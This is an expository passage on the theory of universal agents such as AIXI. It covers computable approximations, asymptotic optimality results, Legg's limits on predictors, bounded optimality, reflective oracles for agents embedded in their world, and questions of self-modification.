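MC-AIXI-CTW doesn't converge to AIXI even if its depth, horizon, simulations and experience all grow without limit. For example, in one environment the agent is tested in cycles 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and must say whether the number of 1s since the last test was even. AIXI eventually passes every test, but a context tree of any fixed depth fails once the tests are too far apart for it to reach back to the previous one. A deeper tree only postpones the failure. MC-AIXI-CTW approximates AIXI only in its design, which uses AIXI's formula with a smaller class of models.

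Self-AIXI and AIQI approach AIXI's performance. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's value under the universal mixture also comes within ε of the optimal value, which AIXI achieves by definition. But the agent converges by gaining experience, not by getting more computing resources, and the result assumes it already has mixtures or predictors that no program can compute. The implemented versions use context trees and have the same short memory as MC-AIXI-CTW.

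The priors on which Grau-Moya and colleagues train their networks converge to M as the limits on steps, program length and output grow, just as Hutter's truncated mixture converges to ξ. The networks would also converge to M if they could represent each prior and training found the right settings, but Grau-Moya and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic. Even with perfect training, no program could compute how high to set the limits for a given accuracy.

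## Whether an incomputable ideal can guide agents that must be computed

Engineers build agents by writing or training programs, and no program can implement AIXI exactly. Theorists disagree about what engineers can still learn from AIXI.

Hutter treats AIXI as a standard to approximate. *From AGI to ASI*, which he co-wrote, compares the theory to thermodynamics, a science that doesn't directly explain how to build a modern engine. In this view, AIXI is the upper limit of machine intelligence, and algorithms that approach it from below show that more computing power can keep improving performance. Hutter and his co-authors concede that brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources for steady gains, and that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

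Leike and Hutter set a stricter test. They consider an ideal useless if an ordinary machine can't approximate it, so they require it to be limit computable. Nearly optimal versions of AIXI meet this requirement under the recursive value. So does another agent they construct, which explores more than AIXI and which they regard as having achieved their goal.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian argue that the target should be the program that does best on a given machine, counting the time it spends computing, rather than an agent that always chooses perfectly. Other critics accept the assumption of unlimited computing power but want the ideal agent to be part of the world it reasons about, as every real agent is.

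### What no computable agent can achieve

AIXI may stay wrong forever about an action it never tries, so one might prefer an ideal that eventually does well in every computable environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this ideal. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to 0 in every such environment. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all cycles so far shrinks to 0, which allows mistakes to continue as long as they become rare.

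No computable agent is even weakly optimal across all computable environments. For any computable policy π, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 for departing from π and 0 for following it. In that environment, π always receives 0 when it could have received 1, so the average gap is always 1.

For any computable discount, strong optimality is impossible even with unlimited computing power. Suppose going up gives a reward of 1/2, going down gives 0, and the discount falls by 10 per cent per cycle. A strongly optimal agent must at some point stop going down three times in a row, because each such run lowers its value to about 0.36 or less. Now take a second environment that is the same until that point, but afterwards gives a reward of 1 for the third consecutive move down and for every further move down in that run. The agent never discovers this reward because it never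 goes down three times in a row, so its value is at most 0.5, while going down from then on has a value of 0.81.

With this discount, an incomputable agent can still be weakly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter's example usually acts as if it were in the first environment on a list that fits its history, but in cycle n it has a probability of 1/n of starting a burst of about log n random actions. The first million cycles contain about 14 bursts on average, none much longer than 14 actions. Because the bursts never stop, the agent eventually discovers any serious error in its model, but they take up a shrinking share of its cycles.

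Some far-sighted discounts rule out weak optimality too. If the discount for cycle k is 1/(k(k+1)), half the weight remaining at cycle t belongs to rewards from cycle 2t onwards. An environment can then require the agent to take an inferior action in every cycle from t to 2t to unlock a better reward. The agent may miss that reward if it stops making these long runs of inferior actions, but each run pulls its average down.

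Lattimore and Hutter give several reasons why engineers need not give up. The environment in which π fails is a single one, about as complex as π, and real environments aren't usually adversarial in this way. One might be if it contained another learning agent, and the two agents could then enter an arms race of growing complexity. For smaller classes of environments, such as those with finitely many states and no randomness, their exploring agent can run on a computer with a random number generator.

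They also suggest that a program with random numbers might be weakly optimal in all computable environments, though they think it unlikely. Legg (2006) makes an argument about predictors in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that also rules out such a program, provided the program always returns an action. With two actions, an environment can calculate how likely the program is to take each one and reward only an action whose probability is below 0.51. The program's expected reward is then less than 0.51 per cycle, when a reward of 1 is available.

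### A limit computable agent that keeps exploring

These arguments don't rule out a limit computable agent, and Leike and Hutter build one from Lattimore's BayesExp. In cycle t, the agent estimates how much it could learn about its environment by only exploring for the next H_t cycles, which cover all but a share ε_t of the remaining discount. If it expects to learn more than ε_t, it explores for all H_t cycles, choosing the actions it expects to learn the most from. Otherwise, it takes one action that is nearly optimal under AIXI's mixture, then repeats the test.

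The threshold ε_t shrinks towards 0, so ever smaller gains in knowledge become worth pursuing. It must not shrink too fast, however, and Leike and Hutter require H_t/(t·ε_t) to tend to 0. For example, let ε_t be 1/√t and let the discount fall by 10 per cent per cycle:

| Cycle t | Threshold ε_t | Length of a burst H_t | H_t/(t·ε_t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 44 | 0.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 66 | 0.066 |
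| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 88 | 0.0088 |

The last column roughly shows what share of its cycles the agent spends exploring. If the amount to learn is limited, the agent can have only about 1/ε_t exploration bursts that each teach it at least ε_t, and each burst lasts H_t cycles. In the other cycles, the agent has little left to learn, so the action that looks best is nearly the best. The average gap therefore shrinks to 0 in every computable environment, including random ones.

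Limit computability is a weak guarantee, though, because a real agent has to stop calculating and act. Suppose we run the approximation for 10^12 steps in every cycle, or for k² steps in cycle k, and take the action it then recommends. The result is a computable policy, so some computable environment gives it no reward. Leike and Hutter's agent avoids this only if it can finish infinitely many steps of computation before each action.

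Asymptotic optimality also doesn't penalize an agent for falling into a trap. Lattimore and Hutter point out that once an agent reaches a place where every action gives a reward of 0 forever, it counts as optimal from then on, because nothing better is available. An agent that investigates everything may well end up in such a place.

### Why strong predictors are complex

The environment that defeats a program need not be much more complex than the program. In Legg's analysis of prediction, the program that generates the adversarial sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions. So a 10,000-bit predictor gets every bit wrong on some sequence generated by a program only slightly longer than 10,000 bits.

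So a predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits must itself be at least about n bits long. If it were much shorter, the sequence that defeats it would have a program of at most n bits, so the predictor would have to learn that sequence too. A short predictor can still learn some complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 eventually succeeds on any sequence that is all zeros after some point, however complex its beginning.

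Legg also shows that slightly more than n bits are enough. The predictor stores the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. To predict bit k + 1, it runs all programs of at most n bits until that number of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then picks one whose first k bits match the data and predicts that program's next bit. Once k is large enough, only the programs that print forever reach k + 1 bits. Legg places no limit on how long each prediction takes.

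These results explain a gap in the cut-down versions of AIXI. Consider a predictor that mixes all programs of at most 1,000 bits that take at most 10^12 steps per bit. Writing down the two limits takes about 50 bits. If the remaining instructions take 500, a program of under 600 bits can output the sequence that defeats the predictor. This program is well within the length limit, but it exceeds the time limit because it has to run the entire predictor for each bit.

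Strong predictors can't be fully analysed mathematically either. Proving that a particular predictor learns all sequences of up to n bits would also prove that no program much shorter than n bits computes that predictor. Gregory Chaitin showed that any given formal system can prove such statements only up to some fixed complexity. Powerful predictors exist beyond that limit, but the system can't prove that any particular one is powerful.

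Legg sees this as a reason to doubt that Solomonoff's elegant model will lead to an equally elegant computable theory. The argument is weaker against Hutter's broader view, which Legg later helped present in *From AGI to ASI*. Programmers do not have to write a complex predictor by hand, because a system trained on a large body of data can get most of its complexity from that data.

### The best program for a given machine

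Russell and Subramanian object to a different feature of ideals like AIXI. These ideals specify the best action after every history without accounting for the time it takes to find that action. A chess program that searches the whole game tree will choose the right move, but it will take perhaps 10^50 times too long and lose on the clock. This problem does not appear in AIXI's formal model because the environment waits for the agent to act.

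They call an agent function feasible for a machine M if some program on M produces each action in time. Far fewer functions are feasible than computable. Their ideal, which they call bounded optimality, is the program

l_opt = argmax(l) V(l, M, E),

where l ranges over the programs that M can run, and V is the expected score when M runs l in environments drawn from a distribution E. In their example, a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs. At least one of them has the highest expected score in tournament chess against a given group of grandmasters. That program exists and runs on the machine by definition, even if nobody knows which one it is.

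Russell and Subramanian find such programs for simple tasks, such as sorting mail before the next letter arrives. Suppose a sorter has three methods of reading an address, and the next letter arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds:

| Method | Seconds needed | Quality of the decision | Chance of finishing in time | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
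| Slow | 7 | 0.7 | 30% | 0.21 |

The slow method makes the best decisions, but a program that uses only the medium method has a higher expected score. Running all three in order and using the best answer available when the letter arrives also scores 0.25. If the next letter always arrived after exactly 10 seconds, the slow method would be best. Under an ideal based only on the quality of decisions, the slow method is the best choice in both cases.

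*From Grind to Grasp* adds that such an ideal leaves out the benefit of reusing the result of a calculation. Calculation takes AIXI no time or resources, so it has no reason to store results. A real agent may benefit from spending an hour building a tool that speeds up its later decisions, but AIXI's formula can't be used to determine when this is worthwhile.

Bounded optimality has its own problems. The best program can be extremely hard to find, and it may be different for each machine. The designer also has to choose a distribution over environments. If the designer chooses AIXI's universal mixture, AIXI's value is an upper limit on every program's score, and the two ideals are compatible. But *From AGI to ASI* acknowledges that critics doubt whether average performance over all computable worlds is the right measure for systems that have to work in ours.

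### Agents outside their own hypotheses

AIXI is harder to compute than the environments in its mixture, so the mixture can't include a world that contains another AIXI. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one player wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. If each player predicts the other by simulation, the first simulates the second, who simulates the first, and so on without end.

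Game theorists call the general difficulty the grain of truth problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if each assigns positive probability to the others' actual strategies. The hard part is finding a rich class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which of those strategies they face.

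An oracle for the halting problem doesn't remove the mismatch between a predictor and its hypotheses. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that stronger oracles also allow new hypotheses, so the mismatch only moves up a level.

A reflective oracle, which can answer questions about programs that consult it, removes the mismatch. Each question specifies a program T, a history and a threshold p. Suppose T prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must treat the probability of a 1 as some fixed number q between 0.3 and 0.5. It answers yes if p is below q and no if p is above q, and it may answer at random if they are equal. Ten questions, each halving the remaining interval, are enough to find q to within about a thousandth without running T.

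The oracle fixes q, which assigns the silent program's missing probability to the two possible outputs. Every program then defines a proper probability distribution, so one can list all the distributions and compute each with the oracle. The class contains a predictor that does at least as well as a weighted mixture of the whole class, up to a constant factor. The adversarial sequence makes this impossible for ordinary computable predictors.

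The oracle also takes care of ties. To choose between left and right, an agent can describe a program that prints 1 with probability

½ + ½ · (value of left − value of right)

and ask the oracle whether this is above 1/2. If the values are equal, the oracle may give either answer, and either action is optimal.

Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used this device in 2016 to give the first general solution to the grain of truth problem. Their reflective oracle is limit computable. Wyeth and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the earlier work had not fully formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original version of the problem, and they supplied one. Players who know the rules of a repeated game eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current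 round end up choosing nearly at random.

Earlier theorems had suggested that no rich class could work. One assumes that every strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart that only takes actions to which the original gives a reasonable probability. With the oracle, a strategy can do the opposite of the t-th deterministic program in cycle t, so that strategy has no such counterpart. But the solution requires all players to consult the same oracle, and it is debatable how natural that is.

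Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent approach to the problem of agents inside their world. Because its oracle is limit computable, an ordinary machine with random numbers can approximate the agent in the limit. Nobody has proved that exact AIXI can be approximated this way. Reflective AIXI was meant to repair AIXI, and it also does better than AIXI on Leike and Hutter's test.

### Predicting one's own actions

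Wyeth and Hutter also study a more direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. It uses the same universal distribution to predict the agent's actions and percepts, as if one process produced both. They show that this can fail in a simple environment where the reward always equals the agent's last action, 0 or 1. For some incomputable sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives the correct rewards tends to 0. AIXI's usual mixture can't fail this way because it gives this environment a fixed positive weight.

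The failure may never occur in practice. Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose those actions itself. Joint AIXI also learns every deterministic environment if the predicted probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments with randomness.

Kusum shows that a reflective predictor can learn such partial rules, including random ones. Suppose every even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. The reflective class contains a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor's probabilities on odd bits. The predictor therefore gives the sequence at least 2^(−c) times the probability that this hypothesis does, where c depends on the hypothesis's length. The probabilities of the odd bits cancel, and the hypothesis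 gives every even bit a probability of 1, so the predictor's probabilities for the even bits have a product of at least 2^(−c). If c is 20, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times. The proof doesn't work for M, because a hypothesis that copies M's predictions need not be in M's class.

Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions as well as their environment. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When a self-predicting agent plays against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates, whereas an agent that considers only the effects of its choice would defect.

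### A program that its surroundings can read or change

Another objection applies even to AIXItl, which is computable. AIXItl is designed on the assumption that it will keep running unchanged, whatever happens in the world. Suppose an inspector reads an agent's program in advance and pays 10 if the program will later turn down an offer of 1. The payment is already settled when the offer comes, so AIXItl accepts the 1. The inspector foresees this and doesn't pay. A trivial program that always declines earns 10. AIXItl could earn 10 only by rewriting itself before the inspection, which none of its actions can do.

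One could connect AIXItl's output to its own program, but after the first change the machine would probably no longer run AIXItl, and the theorems about AIXItl would not apply to it. AIXItl would also start out knowing nothing about self-modification, so it would probably replace itself with something useless. Defenders reply that any agent without prior knowledge has this problem, and that the program that declines wins only because its designer knew the rules of the game.

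A more constructive reply is to run AIXItl inside a larger program. The larger program saves a backup, runs whatever new program AIXItl proposes, and then restores the backup. The proposed programs must be written in a language whose programs always halt. AIXItl can then temporarily change the machine without ceasing to be AIXItl. However, it has no control over the backup and doesn't take into account that the environment might damage it.

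The two sides also disagree about how much AIXI could learn about its own hardware. Its mixture includes programs that simulate a robot with a camera, motors and memory chips, so it could learn a lot about how these parts behave. But its planning formula treats it as free to choose every future action, even if the chips have melted. AIXI would therefore have no reason to protect them unless its experience linked damage with lower rewards.

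Reflective oracles don't fully answer this objection. They let an agent reason about other agents as powerful as itself, but Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power. They consider it an open question how such an agent would handle opportunities to improve its own program.

### What would decide between the views

Russell and Subramanian suspect, without proof, that a design that aims at the perfect choice and is then made faster is a poor starting point for finding the best program. Hutter's view implies that it is a good one. This could be tested on very small machines. There are only about a million 20-bit programs, so a computer could run each of them on a fixed set of tasks with deadlines and compare the best one with cut-down versions of AIXI. If those versions still scored nearly as well as the best program as the machines grew, AIXI would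 be a useful guide for engineers. If they needed exponentially more time to reach the same score, bounded optimality would be the better target. MC-AIXI-CTW doesn't settle the question, because it gains its speed by replacing AIXI's class of environments and its planning method.

Leike and Hutter's standard lacks a useful rate of convergence. No computable rate can hold for AIXI in general, but one might exist for a class of environments that matters in practice. Without one, two limit computable ideals can both meet the standard even if one yields good guidance within a second and the other only after the end of the universe.

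The dispute about agents that are part of their world depends on whether someone can define a version of reflective AIXI with limited computing power and prove that it protects and improves its own program when doing so would increase its reward. Such a proof would show that the AIXI framework can be extended to real agents. A proof that every such version fails in ordinary environments would support the critics who want to start from a different theory.
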